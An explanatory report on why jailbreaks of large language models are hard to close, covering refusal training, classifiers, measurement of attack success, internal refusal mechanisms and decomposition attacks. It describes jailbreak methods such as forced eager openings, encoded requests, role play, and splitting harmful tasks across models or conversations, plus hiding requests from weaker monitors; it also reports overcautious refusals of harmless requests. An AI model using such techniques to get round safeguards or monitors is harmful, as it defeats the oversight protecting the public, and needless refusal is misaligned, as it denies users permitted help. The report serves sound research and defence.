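# Why LLM jailbreaks are hard to close, and whether AI developers want to close them

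## What is a jailbreak, and what would it take to close them all?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a large language model that gets past its safeguards to obtain help its developer meant it to refuse. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions, write software and explain laboratory methods. Some of the information and code they can produce would help someone break into a hospital's computers or make a nerve agent. Developers try to withhold this material, but users have been able to get it since the early chat assistants and still can from far more capable ones.

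*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, formally defines a jailbreak. An attacker starts with a harmful request P that the model M refuses, applies some transformation T to it, and sends the model the new prompt, T(P). The jailbreak succeeds if the model's answer, M(T(P)), fulfils the purpose of P. If the model plays along with the disguised request but gives away nothing usable, the jailbreak has failed.

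### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers make a chat model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the internet. It picks up grammar, facts, programming and chemistry together, and nothing in the process separates useful chemistry from dangerous chemistry. At this point the model only continues text and hasn't learned to help users or decline requests.

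The model learns both habits in the second stage. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the developer uses the ratings to make well-rated kinds of answer more likely. The raters give good ratings to helpful answers and to refusals of harmful requests. Teaching the model to decline such requests is called refusal training. Developers extend it by writing their own attacks and training the model to refuse them.

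Refusal training teaches a model to decline in situations that resemble its training, but the model keeps the knowledge it would need to answer. A developer could try to remove dangerous material before pretraining, and researchers have had some success with this, but the datasets are too big to check completely. Much of the knowledge is also dual use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, the coding ability that makes a model worth a lot of money also makes it somewhat useful to criminals.

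So developers put further safeguards around the model. One kind is a classifier, an automated system that labels requests or answers as allowed or blocked. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. One reads the user's prompt. The other rescores the answer after each word fragment as the model writes it, and cuts it off once the score passes a threshold. A disguised request with a plainly harmful answer may get past the first classifier but be blocked by the second.

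Another layer of defense monitors accounts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, classifiers, and offline detection, in which OpenAI looks for misuse after the conversation and disrupts the people behind it. OpenAI also has the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. Anthropic uses similar defenses for its model Claude Fable 5 and adds access controls.

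Stacking imperfect safeguards is called defence in depth, and Bengio and colleagues draw it as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes rarely line up. If three layers each missed one harmful request in ten, independently of the others, only one harmful request in a thousand would get through all three. But attackers search for a prompt that every layer will miss, and Bengio and colleagues cite research in which attacks designed to break each layer in turn defeated several layers together.

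All this assumes that the developer is running the model. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the user can switch off the outer layers. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, basic techniques also cheaply remove the trained refusals.

### Which failures count

Prompt injection is a related problem in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads for its user, such as a web page or an email. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. People use the terms loosely, though, and Bengio and colleagues apply "prompt injection" to any input designed to get round safeguards.

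A policy gap is harmful output that the developer's own rules or settings allow, so getting it doesn't require a jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute found that some systems answered certain malicious requests directly, even within a category of misuse that the developer was guarding against. Some gaps are deliberate. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities that other widely available models can also find, because it argues that this helps defenders more than attackers. An attacker who asks for the same help will often get it. Anthropic would have to change the rule to prevent this, since making the model more resistant to jailbreaks would have no effect.

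Real jailbreaks vary enormously in seriousness. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unblock things the company blocks only out of caution, from narrow jailbreaks, which unblock a specific harmful behaviour, and universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests to a given system, so whoever has it can reuse it for new requests. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, contrasts it with the one-off case in which "the model said something toxic".

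Sharma and colleagues reason from what a non-expert would need in order to carry out a complex scientific process. The answers must be reliable, because a novice cannot check them. They must also be detailed and specific, and cover the vast majority of the steps. Suppose a project needs ten answers, and each answer from a clumsy jailbreak has a 70 percent chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.7^10, or about 3 percent, and the novice won't know which ones are wrong.

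The distinction matters less in computer security, where a single answer can be enough to cause harm. Under Anthropic's draft grading scale, a jailbreak can get a higher grade if it reveals a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. The industry had no agreed scale when a reported jailbreak led to the temporary shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026.

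### Three demands on a complete fix

In this report, a catch-all mitigation is a safeguard that would stop all jailbreaks, including those not yet invented, without interfering with legitimate use. It would have to keep working even after attackers had studied it.

Sharma and colleagues set similar goals, except that their third is flexibility, meaning that the developer can update the safeguard as new attacks appear. This goal is sensible but weaker, because a safeguard needs regular updates only if people keep breaking it.

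Any two of the three demands are fairly easy to meet. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) uses a harmless example, a model that must never write the word "purple". The simplest defence is to answer "I don't know" to everything. No attack, familiar or new, would beat this defence, even if the attacker had studied it, but the model would be useless.

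Training serves the user much better. Kim and colleagues trained three small open models to avoid the word, and on ordinary questions the models avoided it every time while still making sense. When asked what red and blue make, one replied "a color that is intermediate between the two". After further training on sample attacks, the models also resisted every new attack of the same kind. Training seemed to meet the first two demands, but when the researchers designed attacks specifically against the retrained models, the defence held on less than 9 percent of prompts for each model. These attackers could see the models' inner workings, which attackers of a commercial system usually can't. The models were also weak by present standards, though the rule they broke was a very simple one.

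A plain filter that deletes any answer containing the forbidden word meets all three demands, but only because the rule is exact. If the rule changes slightly, so that the model must not convey the colour, the same filter still meets the second and third demands, because it blocks the word forever and bothers almost nobody. But it fails the first, because it lets through an answer about the shade of a ripe aubergine. Nobody has an exact rule for "helps with a cyberattack", which looks much more like the rule about the colour than the rule about the word.

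### What the numbers measure

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, for which the safeguards fail. This ambiguity can make published rates hard to compare. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two attack methods whose success rates, 89 and 31 percent, measure different things. The first method had 392 tries at each request and counted as a success if its best-scoring answer passed, while the second had a single answer judged. If one try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a request with a 1 percent chance per try has a 98 percent chance over 392 tries.

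The rate also depends on which requests count as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at a test set whose "harmful" prompts include a request for tips on adult dating apps. Of its ten prompts about political activities, they found that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly fine. A model is scored as unsafe even for answering the prompts that are fine.

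Then a person, or more often a program, has to judge whether each answer was harmful, and judges make mistakes. If the true success rate of the attacks is α, the expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each. Because the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on the two systems, the measured success rate is 60 percent for one and 46 percent for the other.

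The false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that a safeguard blocks. The overall rate doesn't show which users are affected. Suppose one legitimate request in 200 concerns computer security, and a classifier wrongly blocks half of those but no other legitimate requests. The overall rate is only 0.25%, but security professionals have half of their legitimate security requests blocked. Outsiders will struggle to check such figures because the developer holds the traffic data. Developers also vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

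For the most serious failures, the UK AI Security Institute measures how many hours its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. This is closer to what we want to know, though Davies calls it a "pretty rough" metric. The time varies widely by subject. His team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse but only about ten minutes on other harmful requests, so a developer can truthfully call a model robust while people on social media post real examples of its toxic answers. The metric also covers only the time to the first success, and anyone who copies the technique afterwards needs no expertise and hardly any time.

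The difficulty of finding a jailbreak can also be measured in money. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models for the research organisation FAR.AI. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked more than 75 percent of the time in at least one of five dangerous domains. Finding one for xAI's Grok 4.5 with their automated search cost about $58. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but they add that this "does not guarantee security". It used common, fixed techniques and left out methods that revise the attack according to a live system's replies, which a determined attacker would use.

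### Cannot, or do not want to enough

Jailbreaks may persist because developers cannot prevent them all. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust and suspects that no provider can achieve perfect resistance at present. Anthropic has an obvious reason to hold this view, since its own products get jailbroken, but the UK AI Security Institute, which has no such reason, has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

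The other explanation is that developers do not want to close them enough to accept higher expenses, slower models, lost customers or delayed releases. The institute's results also give this some support. Differences in general capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness across models, and the institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and resources that companies put into them. Timm and colleagues found that the cost of breaking leading models varied more than a hundredfold. They argue that developers whose models are easier to break could close much of this gap with publicly described methods that their competitors already use.

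Both explanations may be true. There may be a limit to how well any developer can prevent jailbreaks, and several developers may be well below it because they have spent less than the leaders. The differences between companies are evidence that some could do better, but they reveal little about whether the limit exists. The better test is whether the best-defended systems still fail after their developers have made a serious effort.

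## Why can a capable model still be talked out of a refusal?

Refusal training teaches a model to decline to share dangerous knowledge, but leaves that knowledge in the model. A jailbreak is a way to create a situation in which the model fails to refuse. Researchers have several explanations for why such situations are easy to find. The earliest date from 2023, when the best models were far weaker than today's, and later work has confirmed most of them and corrected some. There is less evidence that smarter models will recognize attacks on their own.

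### What safety training competes with

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train models. One is called competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe. These aims usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict. For example, the attacker can add a harmless-looking instruction to begin the answer in an eager tone. The model complies because it has had a lot of training in following harmless instructions. Refusals hardly ever follow eager openings in the text the model learned from, so it goes on to answer the harmful request.

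To test whether the opening caused the model to comply, the researchers replaced it with a plain greeting. GPT-4 then answered 6 percent of harmful requests, down from 22 percent. Another type of attack forbade the phrases models usually use to refuse, and it worked on 25 percent of requests. When the researchers reversed the rules to encourage apologies, the attack never worked.

The other weakness is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can often understand kinds of prompts that it was never trained to refuse. Wei and colleagues put harmful requests into a common computer encoding and asked for answers in the same encoding. GPT-4 answered 34 percent of them and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered 38 percent. Both models had probably learned the encoding during pretraining but had no safety training on it.

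This was a hard test for its time, because the 32 requests came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming (authorised attempts to find weaknesses in a system's safeguards), so the developers already knew about them. Most simple attacks failed most of the time, but combinations of them worked on up to 94 percent of requests to GPT-4. For every request, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. Between them, the three best attacks also worked on 96 percent of 317 new requests to GPT-4 and 99 percent of those to Claude. The researchers checked only whether the answers were on topic, not whether they were accurate.

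Anthropic seems to have trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack on it failed. The model even refused a harmless question framed as role play, yet it remained vulnerable to other types of attack.

Wei and colleagues argued that making models bigger would cure neither weakness. In the usual kind of training from human ratings, the developer maximises something like

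reward − β × D

where the reward reflects the raters' preferences, D measures how far the model has drifted from its pretrained behaviour, and β sets how much drift counts against it. So refusing has a price whenever the pretrained model would have answered. This explains where the pull towards answering comes from, but it doesn't show that the pull must win, since a developer can lower β or add more safety examples. The argument about mismatched generalisation seems stronger to the extent that a bigger model gains new abilities, because safety training then has more ground to cover.

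The three researchers could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models, so they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. Later work mostly supports those hypotheses. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further evidence, from combined attacks, of mismatched generalisation.

In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models an ordinary system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, describing a personality such as a conscientious or an extraverted one. Without an attack, the models refused every harmful request whatever their personality. But when the researchers kept the model and the attack the same and changed only the personality, the success rates changed a great deal. The success rate of one attack on Llama 2 7B rose from 2 percent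 to 58 percent. In another case, changing the personality cut the success rate from 54 percent to 2 percent, and no personality was reliably safer than the others. The researchers suggest that safety training may not carry over evenly from one setting to another. Their models are small and old, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, so the differences may be smaller in current systems.

### Refusals that depend on their first words

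*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) measured why the eager openings worked. It found that refusals are formulaic. The chat version of Llama 2 7B began its replies to 96 percent of the paper's harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

They then tested the base version of the same model, which had no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 69 percent of the requests, but to as little as 2 percent when they forced its answers to begin with a refusal phrase. For another base model, Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85 percent to 1 percent. A base model has already learned from ordinary text that someone who starts by declining rarely goes on to help. So safety training can look successful even if it changes little more than the first few words of an answer.

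To see whether real safety training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the chat models with their base versions, one word fragment at a time, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

Here P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model give to the next fragment x. If the two models agree exactly, D is zero. If the chat model gives a 96 percent chance to a fragment that starts a refusal, the base model gives it 2 percent, and there is only one alternative, D is about 3.6, using natural logarithms. In harmful answers, the researchers found that D was high for the first few fragments and much lower afterwards, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would. As they supplied more of the beginning of a harmful answer, the share of harmful completions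 rose from near zero to over 50 percent.

Researchers call this shallow alignment, and the way developers train models makes it likely. People who write example answers don't naturally write one that starts to explain a crime and then breaks off to refuse. When the model practises on its own answers, it soon learns to open with a refusal. After that, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice in recovering from one.

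A user of an ordinary chat window can't write the start of the model's answer, but can write a prompt that makes a particular start more likely. Repeating the same request may also help an attacker, because the model's output is partly random and will occasionally start differently than usual.

Qi and colleagues tried training models on examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. This made the models noticeably harder to break with several common attacks. *ShallowDefend* (2026), published in October, still describes current alignment as shallow and proposes a different remedy. The model first writes an assessment of the request and a decision, which then governs the answer. The difference between models with and without this training is spread over the assessment and peaks near the decision, so safety no longer depends on a stock phrase. But the decision still comes early,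 and an attacker who can corrupt the assessment may not need to attack anything else.

### What a refusal looks like inside the model

A model represents each fragment of text as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers can look for directions in this space that correspond to particular concepts or behaviours. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction that corresponds to refusing by averaging a model's internal activity over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracting one average from the other.

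The researchers repeated this for 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. When they erased the resulting direction from a model's activity, the model mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the model refused harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. A fairly simple internal signal therefore seemed to control a behaviour that developers had put a lot of work into.

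Erasing the signal requires access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial system don't have. But Arditi and colleagues found that one kind of attack text weakens the same signal without that access. This helps explain how a prompt can stop a refusal without removing any of the model's knowledge. In some models, though, the signal only partly controlled refusal. Llama 2 7B, permanently altered to lack the signal, complied with 23 percent of harmful requests when it had its default system prompt and 80 percent when the researchers removed the prompt.

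Later work has corrected the idea of a single direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used an optimisation method to search for other directions that control refusal and found whole regions of them. Each region is a cone, made up of every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

in which the b's are perpendicular directions and none of the λ's is negative. Moving along any direction in the cone makes the model more likely to refuse. The researchers also found directions that work independently, so that interfering with one leaves the others as they were. A defence that protects only the direction Arditi and colleagues found would therefore leave other parts of the mechanism exposed.

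The single direction was still a decent guide to behaviour. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted directions from 11 sets of requests that models decline for different reasons, including harmful requests, vague ones and ones that need abilities the model lacks. The directions differed considerably, with typical pairs scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet pushing a model along any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal. A developer who simply makes a model refuse more will therefore lose some legitimate uses.

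A jailbreak can work because the model fails to detect the harm in a request, or because it detects the harm and answers anyway. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found both failures by measuring separate signals for harmfulness and refusal. Attacks that give the model a persona lowered the refusal signal, while the harmfulness signal stayed high. Attacks that reword the request lowered the harmfulness signal, and attacks that disguise the request as computer code lowered both.

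The harmfulness signal then returned as the model wrote its answer, although more weakly for the attacks disguised as code. By then the model was already committed to answering, which fits Qi and colleagues' finding about first words. Chua and colleagues found the same internal structure in five families of open models.

They also trained models so that a rise in either signal would raise the other, both while reading the request and while writing the answer. Average attack success fell by a factor of more than four on two small models, with no increase in refusals of harmless requests. The result is encouraging, but the attacks were standard ones. The experiment with the word "purple" in the previous section is a reason to wait for results from attacks designed against this defence before trusting it.

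*Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) offers a related account of how the signal gets lost. Attention is how a model weighs each earlier piece of text when choosing the next one. As attacks on four small open models became more effective, the models gave less weight to the harmful part of the prompt. In Gemma 2 9B, the typical weight fell from about 0.8 of its normal level to about 0.3. When the researchers adjusted the models to concentrate their attention more sharply, the attacks succeeded less often, which suggests that the drop in attention helps the attacks succeed and is not just a side effect.

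Almost all of this evidence comes from open models much weaker than the leading commercial ones, because outsiders can't inspect the internals of the commercial models. Developers can, and some use these internal signals. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of cyber abuse.

### Does a smarter model see through the attack?

One could reasonably hope that these problems will fade as models improve. A model that can do research mathematics should be able to tell that a story about a chemist is really a request for a recipe. If so, safeguards would improve with each new generation without extra work by developers.

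The UK AI Security Institute looked for this effect and found little sign of it. It measured capability by scores on GPQA, a test of very hard science questions. It measured robustness by the average success rate of attacks selected from a public competition to break AI agents, covering several kinds of malicious request. Capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), as the previous section noted. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31 in magnitude, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

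This number has several limitations. GPQA measures scientific knowledge and reasoning, which may be a poor stand-in for the ability to spot a deceptive request. The attacks came from one competition, and other types of attack might give different results. The institute's report covers models released up to October 2025, and the best current ones are far more capable. Most importantly, the developers put different amounts of work into safeguards. Capability may have contributed even less than the figure suggests if the developers of the most capable models also worked hardest on safety, or more if some of them neglected it. Still, the figure does rule out the idea that greater capability reliably made these models more robust.

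Capability can also help the attacker. In the 2023 tests, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo was safe from encoded requests because it couldn't read them, and 91 percent of its replies were unclear. GPT-4 could read the same requests and answered about a third of them. It was, however, better at resisting role play. Wei and colleagues predicted that the next generation might follow a cipher that GPT-4 could not reliably read. Something similar has happened among Anthropic's models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode four ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not.

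The problem gets worse when a weaker system monitors a stronger one. The UK AI Security Institute gives the example of an attacker who talks to the model in a language or encoding that the model can process but the monitor can't. Each ability that the model has and the monitor lacks gives the attacker another possible way to hide a harmful request. For this reason, Wei and colleagues called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. A developer could instead block everything the monitor can't process, but this would also stop people with legitimate reasons to use unusual languages or formats, and it wouldn't catch harmful meanings hidden in ordinary prose.

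### Training a model to reason about the rules

The best reason for optimism is that developers can train a model to apply its intelligence to safety, rather than hope it does so without that training. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. The model can then work out which rule applies to an odd request, whereas older training relied on the request resembling an earlier example.

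This method targets the weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. A general rule may extend to prompts that nobody anticipated, which would reduce mismatched generalisation. The model also reasons before it answers, so less depends on how the answer begins. OpenAI's *o1 system card* reported that the o1 models, an early family trained to reason, improved substantially on the company's hardest jailbreak tests, and called them the company's most robust models to date. The UK AI Security Institute, which has no stake in the method, also lists it among the additions that preceded real progress in some companies' safeguards.

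Training a model to reason about safety rules doesn't entirely remove its old unsafe behaviour, at least in small models. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on examples of this reasoning written by stronger reasoning models. The trained models learned to reason in this style but still produced unsafe answers. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many of the requests that had drawn an unsafe answer got a safe one more than half the time.

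The unsafe answers also resembled what the model would have produced before this training. The researchers cut attack success by an average of 28 to 35 percent, depending on the test set, by choosing from eight answers the one whose internal representation was least like the original model's. So the model could still produce its old behavior after training, and whether it did depended partly on chance. These student models were much smaller than commercial ones and learned from other models' examples, so the result is little evidence of how often a leading model would return to its old behavior. But an attacker who can keep asking may eventually get an unsafe answer from a model that usually refuses.

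GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was the first model the company placed at its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. It refused 91.5 percent of requests on OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share it failed to refuse fell almost fivefold. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques, so Astra's greater capability alone may not have been enough. Still, the result shows that a developer can make a model much more capable and much harder to jailbreak at the same time.

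It is harder to say how much safer Astra is in practice. A fixed set of tests is good for comparing two models on known types of attack, though the comparison would be unfair to Sol if testers had found many of the jailbreaks by attacking it. An attacker would also search for new weaknesses in Astra that the tests don't cover. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company also relies on internal and external red-teaming, new rounds of automated attacks, and regression tests, which check that jailbreaks from earlier testing no longer work. The red-teaming and automated attacks are more informative here, because regression tests can only show that old weaknesses are still fixed.

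The 8.5 percent figure also doesn't translate directly into an attacker's chance of success. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance, an attacker with twenty tries would have an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once. More likely, Astra almost always refuses some of the requests and almost always answers others, so repetition helps less and finding the right type of attack matters more. The results of Park and colleagues also suggest testing a model under many system prompts, because a good score under one may not carry over to another.

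A model can also have a high refusal rate because it refuses too much, as Claude v1.3 did with role play. OpenAI reports that Astra handles challenging unsafe requests better than Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. But the company expected Astra's safeguards as a whole to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants.

Classifiers around a model may stop what the model doesn't refuse, so the model's refusal rate doesn't show how often the whole system fails. This may partly explain why FAR.AI's automated search found no universal jailbreak for Sol, even though Sol refused only 59 percent of the requests in OpenAI's tests. FAR.AI and OpenAI also used different attacks and standards of success.

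### How much ability a jailbroken model loses

Even when a jailbreak gets past a refusal, it may make the model's answer worse, which could also protect the public. Jailbreaks are often long and convoluted, and the model may have to decode a cipher or keep up an elaborate role while it answers. Researchers call the resulting loss in quality the jailbreak tax. In earlier tests on weaker models, it ranged from almost nothing to more than 90 percent, depending on the attack. If the tax were always high, criminals who used jailbreaks would often get unreliable advice.

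Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the tax still applies to stronger models. They collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Nineteen used ciphers, and the rest used methods such as role play or misleading instructions. The researchers applied each jailbreak to harmless multiple-choice questions from five biology and science benchmarks, so they could grade the answers without asking for anything dangerous. To imitate an attacker who tries to get the most out of a jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak on each benchmark.

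They measured the relative loss, which is the drop in accuracy divided by the accuracy without a jailbreak. If a model falls from 80 percent to 72 percent, it has lost 8 percentage points, or 10 percent in relative terms. The averages for the weakest and the strongest setup were:

| Model | Average relative loss | Average loss in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.1% | 20.4 |
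| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 7.7% | 7.1 |

Jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model, did without a jailbreak. Much of the difference between models came from their skill with ciphers. On GPQA questions, models that decoded the text successfully also tended to answer correctly, with a correlation of 0.79. Longer jailbreaks reduced accuracy more than shorter ones, and accuracy fell more on questions that needed reasoning than on those that needed only recall.

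The size of the tax matters a great deal to the novice in the previous section, who needs ten correct answers. If a model answers 90 percent of questions correctly and its mistakes are independent, the novice has about a 35 percent chance of getting all ten right without a jailbreak. A relative loss as large as the weak model's, 33.1 percent, would reduce this to less than 1 percent, while the strong model's 7.7 percent loss would leave about 16 percent.

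The average may also overstate how much protection remains, because an attacker can choose the jailbreak. One automated attack got past the classifiers on nearly every test request and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2 percent. Most of the other jailbreaks in the collection don't defeat Anthropic's current classifiers, so how little they reduce accuracy would matter only if someone made them work again. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop counting on lost ability when they argue that a model is safe. Their conclusion is somewhat more believable because it is awkward for Anthropic.

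The study covered only one company's models, and it assumes that performance on harmless biology questions carries over to harmful ones. Jailbreaks may also interfere less with answering short questions than with long practical work. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40 percent. Jailbreaks may therefore still reduce performance substantially on long projects, though on the question-answering benchmarks the reduction mostly shrank as the models improved.

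## Can a filter catch every harmful request in principle?

Trained refusals sometimes fail, and a jailbroken model can keep most of its ability, so safety depends heavily on the classifiers around the model. A classifier is one kind of filter, meaning here any program that examines a prompt or an answer and passes or blocks it. Developers can make filters more accurate with better data and more computing power, but several groups of researchers have tried to prove that such improvements could never make a filter perfect. Their theorems assume that someone has already made the difficult decision of what the filter should block.

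### The same words from different people

Anthropic has published a detailed list of what its cybersecurity classifiers for Fable 5 should and shouldn't block. It sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays; sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Test break-ins; turning a software flaw into a working attack; finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block for now |
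| Low-risk dual use | Scanning systems that are open to the public; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Fixing known flaws; debugging; analysing logs; taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic prohibits help with activities that are typically much more useful to attackers than to defenders, including some that defenders regularly do in their own work, such as evading security software. For high-risk dual use, Anthropic says that context distinguishes legitimate cases from harmful ones: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?"

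Suppose someone asks for a list of a company's computers that are reachable from the internet. The request is benign if it comes from the company's network administrator doing routine maintenance, and low-risk dual use if it comes from a curious outsider. It is part of a high-risk activity if the outsider is looking for a way in, and part of a prohibited one if the plan is to hold the company's files to ransom. All four people could type the same sentence, so a classifier given only that sentence will either block the administrator or help the extortionist. A better classifier wouldn't solve this, because the text doesn't show who is asking or why. Adding a line about having permission wouldn't help either, because the extortionist could add the same line.

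The developer can sometimes learn this fact another way, for example by checking who its customers are. Anthropic expects to block high-risk requests until it has better controls to limit access to "known good actors". Such controls would let the company help more professionals, but they wouldn't stop a professional who turns to crime or someone who steals a professional's account.

The line between dangerous and safe answers also moves over time. In an example from Anthropic, a jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw, in December 2021 would rate as severe on the company's draft scale, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak and answer would rate zero today, because every scanner now detects the flaw. The danger of an answer therefore depends partly on what other tools can do at the time, which a classifier can't determine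 from the answer alone.

No one can give a classifier a complete list of things to block, either. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) treats the set of harmful intentions as "unknowable in advance". Developers have to use general rules and examples instead, and hope the classifier applies them sensibly to new cases.

### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

A rival could learn a bakery's secret cake recipe by asking ordinary questions. The rival might phone to ask whether the cake is safe for someone with a nut allergy. The next day, one friend of the rival could ask how hot the oven should be for a dense sponge, and another could ask which flour the shop recommends. The staff would be right to answer each question, but after enough calls the rival could bake the cake. Telling the staff to guard the recipe more carefully wouldn't help, because none of them revealed it.

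An attacker who knows how the pieces of a harmful text or program fit together can request each piece in a separate conversation. A filter that judges one conversation at a time will find only acceptable material in each. Researchers call this kind of attack decomposition, and *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) compares it to a mosaic.

In theory, a user can extract any text from a system that may answer only "yes" or "no", one binary digit at a time, much as in Twenty Questions. At eight digits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 conversations. This would be very slow and easy to notice, so it matters mainly as a proof that a filter that checks each answer separately can't guarantee secrecy.

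Decomposition is harder for a novice than for an expert because, as Glukhov and colleagues point out, the attacker must know which pieces to ask for and how to combine them. The rival in the bakery example has to know how to bake, and a person could ask a model for a secret formula letter by letter only if they already knew the formula.

A second model can supply some of the missing skill. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that mostly doesn't. The strong model did the difficult but harmless part of a task, and the weak model did the easy but harmful part. On 300 tasks that required writing code with a deliberate security flaw, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B succeeded 43 percent of the time together, while neither succeeded more than about 3 percent of the time alone.

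The gain was smaller when the weak model was already fairly good at the task. Mistral 7B succeeded 24 percent of the time alone and 50 percent with Claude 3 Opus. The tasks were artificial, and GPT-4 judged the results. All these models are also old now, but success generally rose as either model improved, and today's strong and weak models are both much better.

Strictly speaking, nobody jailbroke the strong model in these experiments, since it never gave help it was meant to refuse. Even a mitigation that stopped every jailbreak wouldn't prevent this kind of misuse. To prevent it, the developer would have to refuse some requests that are harmless in themselves, or find out what users do with the answers.

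The obvious remedy is to judge a user's requests together. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) splits harmful tasks for AI agents into three to nine parts, six on average, and uses three guard models to check whether each part looks harmless alone. These counts give an idea of how many requests a monitor would need to connect.

Sometimes even a user's whole history of requests looks innocent. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes people who sought remote jobs under fake identities and used a model to draft cover letters and answer interview questions. Ordinary job seekers ask for the same things. A monitor would need some other clue, such as several names on one account.

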